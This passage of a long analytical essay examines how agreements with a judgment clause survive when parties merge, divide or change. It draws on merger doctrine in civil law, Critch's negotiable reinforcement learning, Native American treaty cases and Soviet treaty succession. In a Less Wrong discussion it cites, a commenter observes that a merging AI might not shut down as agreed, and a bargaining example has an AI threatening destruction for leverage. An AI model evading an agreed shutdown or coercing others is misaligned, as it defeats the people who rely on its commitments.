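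If A2 began as a copy of A1, the three sets of rules suggest three positions it might hold. As an independent newcomer, it would have no claim under the old agreement and would have to make its own with B. As a licensed copy, it could do the work of judging, perhaps by studying B's plans, but A1 would keep the authority. B would give up 10 regions in either case. A2 would inherit the claim only as a successor, and the third set of rules fits that case badly. One member of a lineage can deliver a route on behalf of all because the customer gets the same route whoever delivers it. But if one copy could settle what counts as cruel on behalf of all, the answer would depend on who spoke first, so A1 would rush to approve B's plans and A2 to condemn them.

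The shared duty also fits badly if B is the one that divides. Suppose it becomes B1 and B2, with 30 regions each. If B had promised to pay A a yearly sum, payment by either would settle the debt for both. But B promised to refrain from something, and B1 can't refrain on behalf of B2. If B1 kept the promise in its regions and B2 didn't, the animals in half of the territory would lose their protection. A promise not to act therefore has to bind every copy of the party that made it. Otherwise, the party could escape the promise by having a copy do what it had promised not to do.

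## Whose judgment counts when a party has merged with another?

A party can also stop existing separately by merging with another. Suppose A merges with C, a neighbor that had nothing to do with the agreement. The new power, AC, holds A's claim against B but thinks partly as C did, so B will want to know whether C's values now help to define what B owes. Or suppose A merges with B. The new power, AB, owns the 60 regions and also holds the right to object to what happens in them. The merger with B is the easier case to start with, because lawyers have a standard answer to it, at least for ordinary debts.

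### When both sides of a promise become one party

Under *Union of qualities of obligee and obligor*, an article of the Louisiana Civil Code, an obligation ends when the same person comes to hold both sides of it. The legal term is confusion, in the old sense of mixing together. A federal appeals court, in a decision on FindLaw, gives the example of a son who borrows money from his father. If the father dies and leaves everything to the son, the son owes the money to himself, so the debt ends.

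The common law once reasoned the same way about marriage. According to Chest of Books' *Merger By Union Of Inconsistent Rights In Same Party*, a text on contract law, a husband used to acquire the right to collect whatever others owed his wife. If he owed her money himself, he could have collected it only by suing himself, so the law treated the marriage as ending the debt.

By this reasoning AB owes nothing and may go ahead in all 60 regions. If only A and B had a stake in the promise, that would be hard to criticize. Even before the merger, A could have released B from the restrictions in the 10 regions, and A's people now share in the 10 units a year those regions earn.

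But other people may have relied on the promise. Suppose a neighboring power, D, has sent its herds to winter in the closed regions for generations because it trusted B to keep its word. D loses the same winter pasture whether B breaks the promise or absorbs the party that received it. The story of the son and his father involves no third party like D. It shows that nobody can usefully sue himself, but not that everyone else has stopped caring whether the duty continues.

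Some legal codes protect the rights of third parties in a merger. In the English version given in French Business Law's *Article 1349 of the French Civil Code*, the merger ends the claim "subject to rights acquired by or against third parties". If D had leased the pasture, it could probably keep the lease. If D had only relied on the promise, it might have no such right, and the animals certainly wouldn't. Drafters who want a judgment clause to survive a merger of the two sides therefore need to give somebody else the power to enforce it.

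They could do so by making D a recipient of the promise alongside A. Where several creditors share a claim, French law ends only the share of the creditor who merges with the debtor, and so does Louisiana law (Justia, *Solidary obligations*, 2011). This works well for money. If B owes A and D 1,000 units in equal shares and then merges with A, AB still owes D 500. But it works badly for a promise to avoid cruelty, for the reason Palmer gave about promises of half strength. AB might claim that it may now open 5 of the 10 regions, and D could fairly answer that B's promise to D covered all 10 and that D has released nobody.

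An agreement can survive A's merger with a power that has only a secondary role in it. Suppose another power, E, had guaranteed B's promise to A. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Obligation of the surety*, a guarantor goes free if the creditor merges with the main debtor, but the main debtor remains bound if the creditor merges with the guarantor. So if A merged with E, B would still owe its whole duty, now to AE.

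In droit-bilingue.ch's edition of the Swiss *Code of Obligations* (1911), an obligation that ended because creditor and debtor merged revives if the two capacities separate again. If AB broke up after a century, the restored A could hold the restored B to the old promise, though it could not get back whatever AB had destroyed in the meantime. The choice of reference version would then matter a great deal, because after a hundred years under one government A might have picked up B's tolerance and object to B's plans in only 2 regions. The current-version rule would close those 2 regions, while the signing-time rule would close 10.

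A should consider this before it merges, especially if it asked for the clause as protection against its own future indifference. Half of AB will be the party that A wanted to restrain. A's negotiators could ask for AB's founding law to include A's standard for the 10 regions, with a court or D to enforce it. This would be a new promise to new recipients, because after the merger nobody could insist on the old one.

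### What AC would judge

When A merges with C, someone other than B still holds the claim, so B's promise to A survives and the dispute is about what it requires. B made no promise to C and never studied C's standards, but the merged party, AC, can reply that it is the only A that exists.

Before deciding whether to accept this, B would need to know what AC's judgment is. Suppose A has not drifted and would still bar 10 regions, while C would bar those 10 and 20 more. AC might score each of B's plans with a weighted sum of A's and C's scores, and call the plan cruel if the total is negative. Say A and C both score the plans for the first 10 regions at −2. For the next 20 regions, A scores the plans at 1 and C at −2. Both score the plans for the remaining 30 at 1.

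If w is C's weight and 1 − w is A's, the total for each of the 20 disputed regions is (1 − w) × 1 + w × (−2) = 1 − 3w, which is negative whenever w is more than a third. With equal weights, AC therefore closes 30 regions, as C would have alone, although by A's judgment nothing is wrong in 20 of them.

The weights mean little until A and C agree on a scale. If C had expressed the same disapproval as −8 instead of −2, the total would be 1 − 9w, and C would need a weight of only a ninth to get its way. The plans don't show whether C's −2 is as bad as A's −2.

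AC's judgment could instead be the result of a bargain. C might want a strict standard on animals, and A might want to use C's harbor. A could accept C's standard in exchange for the harbor, and AC would then apply that standard to B's regions. A would gain at B's expense, because B would lose 20 units a year under the stricter standard and A would lose nothing. It's also doubtful whether the result is a judgment about cruelty at all, since it might have been different if C's harbor had been less useful to A.

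### Weights that move with events

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports using a fixed weighted sum. A plan is Pareto optimal if no change to it would make one party better off without making another worse off. Harsanyi showed that if two people share the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, a Pareto optimal plan for someone acting on behalf of both is one that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their interests. But two powers that merge have usually been separate for a long time, and will disagree about facts as well as values.

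*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them. In its example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color.

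If the robot always splits the cake, each player gets 20. Suppose it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green. Alice is 90% sure it will look red and Bob is 90% sure it will look green, so each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, and both prefer this policy before they see the cake. A robot that puts a fixed weight on Alice's interests can't follow it. Such a robot always gives Bob the cake if her weight is below a third, always gives Alice the cake if her weight is above two thirds, and always splits it in between. At the two borderline weights the robot may choose between two of these options, but one player still gets no more than 20. The color matters only because Alice and Bob disagree about it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare the robot to a person who holds the stakes when two friends bet on the year Michael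 Jackson was born.

The same thing happens in general. Suppose A gave a probability of 0.9 to a great drought in the coming century and C gave it 0.3. At the merger, they want a Pareto optimal plan for AC. Any such plan maximizes some weighted sum of what A and C each expect from it, using their own probabilities. A weights whatever AC would do in a drought by 0.9, and C weights it by 0.3. So in the part of the plan that deals with a drought, A's interests already have three times their initial weight relative to C's.

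Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) state this as an updating rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. A party's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. If A and C start with equal weights and the drought comes, A's product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and C's is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total of 0.60 gives A a weight of 0.75 and C 0.25. If the drought doesn't come, the products are 0.05 and 0.35, so A's weight falls to 0.125 and C's rises to 0.875.

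These shifts compound over centuries. If A outpredicted C by the same margin a second time, A's weight would be 0.9. After ten such events in a row, the ratio of A's weight to C's would be 59,049 to 1, and C's values would hardly count.

C would have little reason to complain, since it would have agreed to this at the merger. But Desai and colleagues worry that the losing party "may be tempted to end cooperation", and they tested how its prospects would look from its own point of view. They simulated an agent crossing a grid on behalf of two principals. One believed every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach one square. The other believed moves failed a fifth of the time and wanted a different square.

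In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for the second principal's square. Each success raised the first principal's relative weight by a quarter, so eight in a row raised it about sixfold, and by the ninth frame the agent had turned toward the first principal's square. Until then, the second principal would still have rated its own chances highly. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had assigned failure zero probability, so its weight dropped to zero at once. The grid is tiny and the principals were only sets of assumptions in a program, so the experiment confirms how the rule behaves but doesn't show whether real parties would accept it.

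One of the paper's reviewers, whose comments NeurIPS (2018) published, doubted that they would. The reviewer wrote that people often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favors somebody else, and that they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Another reviewer thought the rule would discourage cheating, because a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch is less confident about this and lists the temptation to misreport beliefs as an unsolved problem. The theorem also assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If A and C talked until they agreed about the drought, their weights would never change.

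### What the drought has to do with calves

Critch's result is about a machine that chooses actions for two players. A judgment clause depends on what a party would conclude, so applying the result to AC extends it. AC could let its weights shift when it divides its budget and still hold a fixed view of cruelty. But if AC uses one set of weights for everything, its view of cruelty will change with its forecasts.

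In the example, AC closes the 20 disputed regions if C's weight is more than a third. The drought lowers that weight from a half to a quarter, so AC reopens them.

| Whose judgment counts | Regions closed at the merger | After a drought | If no drought comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as it was before the merger | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AC with fixed equal weights | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| AC with shifting weights | 30 | 10 | 30 |

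The calves are the same in the last two columns. B's duty depends on the weather because A and C once disagreed about it. A and C each accepted that risk in return for something, as Alice and Bob did, but B was not one of the players, and a plan that is Pareto optimal for A and C can be arbitrarily bad for B.

A's better record of prediction doesn't give AC much reason to prefer A's values, though it is a good reason to trust A's forecasts. AC might answer that A probably understands the world better and deserves to be heard, but the clause already gives the judge the relevant facts, so A's forecasting record adds little. Critch finds the result "a little counterintuitive" for a similar reason. Mathematically, the weights behave as if AC were gradually learning which party's values were correct, and he notes that someone who worked this way might feel that they were finding the answer to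 a moral question. An AC that reopened the 20 regions might sincerely report that it had reflected and changed its mind.

The endorsed-change rule wouldn't protect B from this. A approved the merger and the method of shifting the weights, so A has approved in advance every later judgment that AC reaches by that method. Critch and Russell, who extend the result to contracts and treaties, observe that such agreements implicitly settle bets and work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them afterwards. B has even less reason to uphold its agreement, because it placed no bet.

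### Building a joint successor

AC's makers would have to design it, and *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), an essay on Less Wrong, argues that designing a successor is much the same problem as cooperating with a stranger. In both cases an agent needs some assurance that the other agent will act in a way that serves its goals, but the other may be as complex as it is, and so too complex for it to fully understand. If an agent insists on successors that it can fully understand, they will get weaker with each generation. The essay concludes that a good theory of cooperation between AIs would also explain how a single AI could safely modify itself.

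This analogy has some mathematics behind it, but commenters pointed out that a stranger can fake the evidence about what it is, while a builder can watch its successor being built. A merger falls in between, because A can watch AC being built but must rely on what C says it wants.

In the discussion under the essay, a commenter proposed a procedure for two AIs to merge. They bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it somewhere that both can monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. The commenter thought the two AIs could design the process so that any deviation by one would help the other. Another commenter replied that the last step is vulnerable, because one of them might not shut down. If A merged with C this way but didn't shut down, B would have to deal with both A and AC as claimants.

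Another participant, asked how anyone could combine two sets of goals, suggested a weighted sum, "with weights determined by bargaining". The bargaining depends on what each side could do if the talks failed. In one example, an AI that cares only about paperclips has a button that could destroy half of what the other AI values, so the merged AI makes more paperclips. Critch likewise says that a workable theory has to allow for each side's best alternative to an agreement. This is a sensible way to avoid a war, but C's weight in AC may then reflect the size of C's army, and B would be giving up 20 regions because C could have done A a great deal of damage.

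The same discussion suggests a way to keep the weights from shifting. A person who is 90 percent sure a coin will land heads makes the same choices as one who thinks the odds are even but cares nine times as much about what happens on heads as on tails. So A and C could agree to call the chance of drought 50 percent and treat their disagreement as a difference in how much each cares about the two possible futures. AC's weights would then stay equal forever. But A's interests would still count three times as much as C's in a drought, because the dependence on the weather would have moved from the weights into the values. B would still lose 10 or 30 regions, even though AC could truthfully say that it had never changed.

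A can protect its own standard by choosing a better test for successors. A companion post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, discusses a program that accepts a successor only if the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. A could similarly accept only a successor that bars every region A would bar. Unlike a tolerance of 5 regions either way, this condition keeps the standard from loosening over repeated mergers, as long as each successor is at least as strict as the one before. It protects the animals in the 10 regions, but it does nothing for B, because it doesn't limit how many regions a successor can bar.

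### Keeping A's judgment separate

The simplest way to protect B is to let AC enforce the claim or give it up, while "cruel" keeps meaning what A would have judged cruel before the merger. B would then give up 10 regions whatever C thought. Under the signing-time rule this happens automatically. Under the current-version rule, the drafters would have to say that the agreement uses A's judgment as it stood at the merger. B would bear the risk that A's judgment drifted before that date, but not the risk that C's judgment would change the standard.

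There is a fair case for letting AC decide. When two firms merge, their employees generally take instructions from the combined management, and people accept this as normal. A's people may also have married C's people and forgotten the old border, so a standard that belongs to A alone might seem outdated to them. If B accepted that A could change through immigration or a new religion, AC might argue that a merger should be treated the same way.

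The employee can resign if she dislikes the new management, though. B can't leave as easily if it has built cities in the regions it would have to hand back. Mergers can also repeat. If A merges on equal terms with C, and AC then merges on equal terms with another power, A's share of the judgment falls to a quarter. After five such mergers it is 1/32. A party that drifts at least starts out as the one B bargained with, but a few mergers can leave that party with almost no say in what its own clause means.

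Someone has to maintain a separate standard, and AC is a poor choice because it gains nothing from being accurate. A better choice would be a panel that A and B appointed together before the merger, with access to A's archives and, while they are still alive, some of A's old judges. A legal entity such as the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose might keep the standard on file while the agents inside it merged. Courts have had to decide who speaks for tribes that merged after signing treaties, usually without any such preparation.

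A separate standard also protects A less than it might hope if C is the laxer party. Suppose C objects to none of B's plans and has most of the weight in AC. A's old standard would still formally close the 10 regions, but AC could sell B a release from it the next day. If A wants its standard to outlast a merger with a more indifferent power, it has to restrict who can grant releases as well as who can judge, for example by requiring the panel's consent or D's.

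## How does the law decide who stands in for a signatory that no longer exists?

AC could hold A's claim against B and still have no say in what "cruel" means. Courts often reach this kind of result when the parties to an old agreement have merged, scattered or dissolved. They treat whose understanding gives the words their meaning as a separate question from who may rely on those words now. Similarly, a woman who inherits a house may also inherit a right to cross the neighbor's field, but the path stays where the old deed put it, even if she wants it elsewhere.

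Some of the fullest examples come from the treaties between the United States and Native American nations. The signers are dead, and many tribes have since merged, divided or moved, often because the United States forced them to. American courts still apply the treaties, so they have had to decide what the promises meant and who holds them.

### Reading a treaty as its signers understood it

In 1863, two bands of Chippewa ceded a large tract to the United States. At their request, the treaty reserved 640 acres for a chief whom the Americans called Moose Dung. He died in 1872. In 1891 his son leased a ten-foot strip of the riverbank to two men who were building a sawmill. Three years later he leased a larger lot, including the strip, to a man named Jones, this time with the approval of the Secretary of the Interior. The older lease needed no such approval if the treaty had given the chief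 full ownership of the land, not just a right to live on it.

In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a treaty had given a Chippewa chief full ownership of a tract of land. The Court said that judges must read a treaty with a tribe as its members would naturally have understood it, not by the technical meaning of the words to lawyers. It also held that the tribe's own customs determined who inherited the land, regardless of state law or any decision by the Secretary of the Interior.

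The rule about meaning would help B, since the signatory's judgment limits B's loss to 10 regions. B's position is close to that of the United States, which also took land and made promises in return. But the justices adopted the rule to protect the party that gave up the land. They pointed out that American diplomats had drafted the treaties in their own language and hired the interpreters, and that the tribes knew only what the interpreters told them. Later courts added that judges should resolve doubtful wording in the tribes' favor. If B's lawyers had written the clause in a language that A's negotiators barely knew, and the records left it unclear whether "A" included later versions of A, this reasoning would help A. If the two sides bargained as equals, the only part of the rule that carries over is that words take their meaning from the people who agreed to them.

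The signers' understanding is harder to apply when conditions have changed. In 1854 and 1855, Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, made a series of treaties with tribes to clear land for settlers. He read out a text drafted in advance, and interpreters translated it into Chinook jargon, a trade language of about 300 words. The tribes gave up most of their land and kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the other citizens. Fish were plentiful then, but by the early 1970s they were scarce, and the tribes were taking about 5 percent of the catch in Washington State. State officials argued that the clause gave each tribal fisherman only the same chance as anyone else.

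In 1974, federal judge George Boldt ruled that the tribes could take up to half of the fish available at their traditional places after enough had escaped to spawn. If 100,000 salmon are heading for those places and 40,000 must spawn, the tribes may take up to 30,000. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the division in *United States v. State of Washington* (1975). The judges reasoned that a tribe and the United States had bargained as formal equals, and that half best matched what the tribes would have expected if they had needed to divide the fish at the time of the treaties.

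Nobody at the treaty councils had considered dividing the fish, so the judges worked out what the signers would have expected. This is about as close as the treaty cases come to applying a judgment clause. In *Kennedy v. Becker* (1916), the Supreme Court had instead called it "idle to suppose" that the signers of another treaty had anticipated modern conditions, and let the state regulate the tribe's fishing. So judges who agree that the signers foresaw nothing may still disagree about whether to imagine what they would have thought. A judgment clause at least settles that question by requiring judges to do so.

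### Who may rely on the treaty today

To hold treaty rights under the 1975 decision, a present-day group must descend from a tribe that signed and must have maintained an organized tribal structure. The judges found that the Stillaguamish and Upper Skagit tribes met this test, although the federal government did not then recognize either as an organized tribe. Officials could deny an unrecognized tribe other benefits, but only Congress could take away its treaty rights, and only by acting unequivocally. In any long agreement, if B's own ministers could decide that A no longer existed, B could end its obligations by announcing that they had lapsed.

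Five more groups soon made claims, among them the Samish, the Snoqualmie and the Duwamish. Everyone agreed that their members descended from tribes that had signed. The Ninth Circuit explained in *United States v. State of Washington* (1981) that the test serves only to establish that the group making the claim is the group named in the treaty. A tribe passes if "some defining characteristic of the original tribe persists in an evolving tribal community." It may change its government and customs, and it need not have had much of a government in 1855, since Stevens had often grouped loose bands together and called them tribes.

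In Parfit's terms, the test depends on continuity more than connectedness. It doesn't consider whether the present members think as the signers did, about fishing or anything else. The judges can accept this much change because present opinions don't fix what the treaty means. If the present tribe's judgment defined the right, as under the current-version rule, the United States would have had good reason to demand a much closer resemblance to the signers. Drafters who separate the question of who succeeds a party from the question of what the agreement means can therefore let a party change a great deal without adding to the other side's burden.

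The five groups still lost, because their governments had not controlled their members' lives and the members had not lived in distinct communities. But their ancestors had stayed off the reservations because the reservations were inadequate, and for long periods the United States had discouraged Indians from living in separate communities. The judges acknowledged that some might call the result unjust, but said the communal nature of the rights required it. Judge William Canby dissented. He thought the lower court's findings rested on the mistaken idea that a tribe needs federal recognition, and he wanted new findings that considered how loosely the tribes had been organized in the 1850s.

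The dissent seems right that a test of continuity should start from what the signatory was like. A worse problem, which the ruling also leaves unsolved, is that the party that made a promise may have helped break up the party that received it. B could resettle A's people in small groups across its cities, wait a century, and then ask which organized community still held the claim. A and B could prevent this by agreeing that a break in A's continuity doesn't count if B caused it.

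The Snoqualmie case also shows how much depends on who examines the history. According to Courthouse News, the Interior Department recognized the tribe in 1999 after finding that it had existed continuously since 1855, the opposite of what Boldt had found. When the tribe later sued over hunting and gathering rights under the same treaty, the Ninth Circuit's *Snoqualmie Indian Tribe v. Washington* (2021) upheld the dismissal because the court had decided four decades earlier that the Snoqualmie were not a treaty tribe. Courts have good reasons not to retry old questions forever, but if one early ruling on standing lasts as long as the agreement, the parties should choose carefully who makes it and what evidence that body must hear.

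### Tribes that merged and tribes that left

Two years after the Stevens treaties, the United States created the Muckleshoot reservation and settled people there from tribes that had taken part in two different treaties, along with some who apparently had taken part in neither. No Muckleshoot tribe had existed before. State officials objected that its members would be able to fish at the traditional places of all the tribes that had joined it. The 1975 court accepted the Muckleshoot as successor to the tribes that had signed. It found no merit in the objection, because a member could fish at only one place at a time and the tribes' share at the traditional places was still limited to half.

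The ruling bears on AC's claim against B. A merged party can take over an old right without increasing the burden on the other party if something independent of the merger limits the total. Half of the salmon is such a limit, and A's standard from before the merger would serve as the limit for AC.

Merging was not always enough. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit rejected the Suquamish's claim to the rights of the Duwamish because shared ancestry didn't show that the Duwamish had decided as a community to unite with the Suquamish. By that standard, C could not take over A's claim merely because many of A's people had moved to C and married there.

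The hardest disputes arose when signatories divided. In 1989 the Colville Confederated Tribes, a group of eleven tribes in Washington State, asked to join a lawsuit over fishing in the Columbia River on behalf of six of those tribes. All six traced their ancestry to groups represented in the treaties of 1855. Five of them, including the Wenatchi, were parties to the Yakima treaty, which combined fourteen tribes into one new nation. The five had never moved to that nation's reservation, and Chief Moses, who spoke for most of them, later negotiated a separate one.

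In *United States v. State of Oregon* (1994), the Ninth Circuit said that five tribes would not have lost their treaty rights just by joining the Colville confederation. But it held that the rights belonged to the nation the treaty had created, and that the tribes lost them by deliberately separating from that nation. Six months later, the court added that failing to move to a reservation was only one consideration in deciding whether a group had kept enough political continuity with the signers to count as the same tribe, but it did not change the result.

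The sixth group was the Chief Joseph Band of the Nez Perce. In 1855 its leader signed a treaty that reserved about 7.5 million acres for the tribe. In 1863 the United States pressed the tribe into a new treaty that took about 90 percent of this land. Fifty-one leaders signed, but the band refused. After a war in 1877, the army sent the survivors to Kansas and then Oklahoma, and 150 of them eventually settled at Colville. The judges held that the band had withdrawn from the Nez Perce Tribe by 1863 at the latest and so could not use the fishing rights in the 1855 treaty.

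The band lost its standing under the treaty of 1855 after refusing to give up most of what that treaty had promised. The court's reasoning is consistent, because the tribe as a whole held the rights and the tribe continued without the band. But the outcome would be troubling as a general rule for parties that divide. Suppose B has promised A to keep out of 10 regions. One branch of A, A1, agrees to release B from the promise in 9 of them, and another branch, A2, breaks away in protest. If A1 counts as the continuing party, B has to keep out of only 1 region, and A2 has no claim even though it tried to hold B to the whole promise. B would therefore have an incentive to offer bad terms and see which branch accepted them. An agreement could avoid this by providing that a branch keeps its share of the claim if it leaves over a proposal to weaken the agreement.

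A group that leaves its reservation doesn't always lose its treaty rights, because some treaties are clear about who may use them. In *Northwestern Band of the Shoshone Nation v. Greg Wooten* (2023), Idaho officials believed that a hunting right in an 1868 treaty belonged only to people who lived permanently on a reservation. JURIST's *US appeals court rules in favor of Native American tribe’s hunting rights* (2023) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected this view and held that the only conditions on the right concerned the ownership and occupation of the land, the presence of game, and continued peace.

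### The Wenatchi and their neighbors

The Wenatchi returned to court with another agreement. The treaty of 1855 had promised a separate reservation, six miles square, at their main salmon fishery. The United States didn't begin to survey it for almost forty years. When a surveyor started work, an Indian agent ordered him to destroy his markers and survey land by a mountain lake instead. An old man asked whether the president thought a salmon was an eagle that lived on a mountaintop.

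The government then offered to buy the reservation, and the Yakama Nation sold it in 1894 for $20,000. Four Wenatchi leaders attended the first talks, where the government's agent promised that the Wenatchi would keep the lawful use of the fishery. The four leaders were absent when the talks resumed. One Yakama speaker said that he had no right to sell land that belonged to the Wenatchi, and the Yakama agreed only after the agent repeated that the government would keep its promise to the Wenatchi. The written agreement did not mention Wenatchi fishing rights.

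A century later, the Yakama obtained an injunction that stopped the Wenatchi from fishing there. The Wenatchi appealed, and after a trial the judge found that the tribes shared the fishing rights. The Ninth Circuit upheld that finding in *United States v. Confederated Tribes* (2010). It relied on a transcript of the talks, which showed that the Native American participants had understood the sale to protect the Wenatchi. It also rejected the Wenatchi's argument that the Yakama had sold all their rights at the fishery, because under the text the Yakama gave up only the exclusive rights that came with the reservation.

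Here the Yakama Nation opposed a reading that its own earlier leaders had insisted on, and it lost. Its standing was clear because it was the same nation that had made the sale and had used its rights without a break. But its present view of the agreement carried no special weight against the record of what people had understood in 1894. The nation was probably defending its share of the fish, as litigants do, and nothing suggests that its values had drifted. Either self-interest or changed values would be a reason not to let the present holder of a right define it, particularly when a neighbor depends on the old meaning.

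### Settling the meaning together

Sovereign states often have no court that can rule on a disputed term, so they have to settle it themselves. Article 31(3) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, allows for this. It requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account any later agreement between the parties about its interpretation or application, and any later practice that establishes their agreement about what it means.

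Gardiner's *Treaty Interpretation* (2015) says that a clear agreement between the parties will usually be the strongest consideration in interpreting a treaty. It quotes the jurist James Crawford, who holds that the parties "own the treaty", and that the parties are the states it binds at the relevant time. If a treaty has two parties, they can interpret it jointly, just as they can amend it. Under this rule, A and B could agree today that "cruel" covers 18 regions, and that would be the answer even if the signatory would have said 10. In effect, the reference version would be the current A and the current B together.

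A document that one side writes alone can gain the same force if the other accepts it. The United States and Canada signed a tax treaty in 1980, and the U.S. Treasury published an explanation of its terms. Canada's finance department later confirmed that a revised version accurately recorded what the negotiators had understood. Gardiner discusses a case in which a Canadian appeals court then used the explanation to help decide whether Canada could tax a lump-sum pension payment.

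Such a document is only an argument unless the other side accepts it. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. In 1985, officials in Ronald Reagan's administration announced that it allowed the development and testing of space-based defenses that used new technologies. The Soviet government and leading American senators rejected this reading, and Bill Clinton's administration returned to the older one in 1993. Reagan's officials said the negotiating record showed that the Soviets had never agreed to the stricter ban, not that the United States had changed its mind. An A that wanted 30 regions would probably likewise claim that its ancestors had always meant 30.

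Conduct can also establish agreement. Suppose B has kept out of 12 regions for a century, and A's officials have regularly thanked it for honoring the clause. A could argue that the two sides have come to agree on 12. If B left the extra 2 alone only because the soil was poor, B would be wise to say so in writing. Wessel (2004), in *Relational Contract Theory and Treaty Interpretation*, proposes giving current practice more weight in treaties that govern repeated dealings, such as the use of a shared river, than in one-time settlements such as an armistice. This is a law student's proposal for reform, and the agreement between A and B would be hard to classify under it because the transfer of land happened once, while B's duty continues for centuries.

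Joint interpretation protects A and B from each other but not anyone else. If both become indifferent to animals, they can agree that "cruel" covers nothing. Gardiner advises caution where a later agreement affects rights that individuals or companies have already acquired, or seems to change a treaty without following its amendment procedure. He also notes that interpreters need only take later agreements "into account", though he finds it hard to name a case where something else outweighed a clear later agreement. So a neighbor like D would need its own right here, just as it would if A merged with B.

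### Four successors to the Soviet Union

Applying Article 31(3) requires knowing who the parties are. In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which limited each side's long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving such weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, these four states and the United States agreed that the four would take on the Soviet obligations together, and that "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" in the treaty would mean all of them. The successors shared the old Soviet limits instead of each getting a full allowance, much as A's branches might share one vote. Each also took part in the commission that dealt with questions about the treaty.

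After Lisbon, an agreement on what a term of START I meant would have needed five states instead of two. In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament tried to settle one question alone by approving the treaty on the condition that Ukraine had to eliminate only part of the arsenal on its territory. The United States and Russia did not accept this. The parliament dropped the condition a few months later, after negotiations in which Ukraine obtained security assurances and compensation, and START I took effect in December 1994.

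The ABM Treaty had no such settlement. In 1997 the United States and the same four states signed a memorandum under which the four would have jointly succeeded the Soviet Union as one side of the treaty. They also signed statements about which defenses against shorter-range missiles the treaty allowed. The Clinton administration never sent the memorandum to the Senate, and none of these agreements took effect. It therefore remained unclear whether the United States could settle a disputed term with Russia alone or needed all four states. Some American opponents of the treaty argued that it had lapsed along with the Soviet Union. These questions were still unresolved when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

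If an agreement's meaning depends on what the present parties agree it means, a dispute about who succeeds a signatory also leaves the meaning open. When A divides into A1 and A2, B can't safely negotiate a definition of "cruel" with either of them until somebody decides who counts as A. The tribal cases avoid this problem because a judge can find out what the signers understood in 1855 without knowing who their heirs are. Drafters who like the flexibility of Article 31(3) should therefore also write a succession rule, and provide that the signatory's understanding governs until it is settled who the successors are.

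### Past understandings and ideal judgments

Courts interpreting tribal treaties do take new facts into account. The Lummi, another tribe in the 1975 case, had fished with nets set on reefs near the shore, but by the 1970s traps and heavy fishing had driven the salmon into deeper water. The court held that the tribe's traditional grounds could extend to where the fish now swam, since fishermen had always moved to wherever the catch was best. In *Herrera v. Wyoming* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court asked what the Crow would have understood by "unoccupied" land in an 1868 treaty. It concluded that the term meant land where no outsiders lived, so creating a national forest did not make the land occupied.

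In both cases the judges applied the signers' own idea to a changed world, without asking how the signers might have revised it after years of study and argument. Even the division of the salmon rests on what the tribes would have expected in the 1850s, not on what they would have thought fair after studying ecology. A judgment clause allows for such revision, because it refers to what the signatory would conclude on reflection.

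The difference could change the number of regions closed. Suppose the signatory, with the views it held at signing and all the facts about B's plans, would have objected to 7 regions, and to 3 more only after following an argument about pigs that nobody had yet put to it. A judge who used the method of the treaty cases would close 7 regions, and one who applied the clause as written would close 10. The treaty cases wouldn't support B if it cited them for the smaller number, because the tribes and the United States never agreed to be governed by anyone's improved judgment.

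The Vienna Convention's rules fit a judgment clause a little better than they first appear to. Mayer (2020) explains in *Treaty Interpretation Under a Covenant Paradigm* that interpreters start from a treaty's text and treat the parties' separate intentions as supplementary, mainly useful for confirming a reading or resolving an ambiguity. When the text itself says that A's reflection decides the matter, an interpreter who follows the text has to reconstruct what A would have thought, even though the rules otherwise seem to leave little room for doing so.

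The evidence for doing so will be much poorer than in the treaty cases. In 1893 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs told his agent to record the talks over the fishery with great care, and the agent hired a stenographer. The transcript helped decide a lawsuit 116 years after the sale. A transcript can't contain a conclusion that A never reached, but A and B could record A's negotiators arguing through a few dozen invented cases before signing. That record would show which kinds of argument had changed the negotiators' minds.

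## Can a party gain by changing what it would conclude?

A record of the negotiators' arguments helps B if A later lies about what it thought at signing. It helps much less if the clause follows A's present judgment, because A can then change that judgment. Suppose A notices that it would be better off if it were the kind of party that objects to B's plans in 30 regions, and starts changing itself into one. This is strategic reshaping, in which a party modifies itself to change what it would conclude, and so what the agreement requires.

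Strategic reshaping differs from lying. If A calls the plans for 30 regions cruel but would, on honest reflection, object to only 10, it is lying. B still owes only 10, and a private letter or a careless minister may expose the lie. If A has really changed and would now object to all 30, there is no lie to expose, and under the current-version rule B owes 30.

The timing of A's change also matters. If A changes before signing, B can study A and offer less or walk away, but after signing B has already settled its terms.

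### Splitting one unit

Economists have worked out in some detail what a party can gain by distorting its values before a deal. They usually start from a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Kıbrıs (2008) explains it in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Each side puts a value on every possible agreement and on the failure of the talks. Nash's rule selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with failure.

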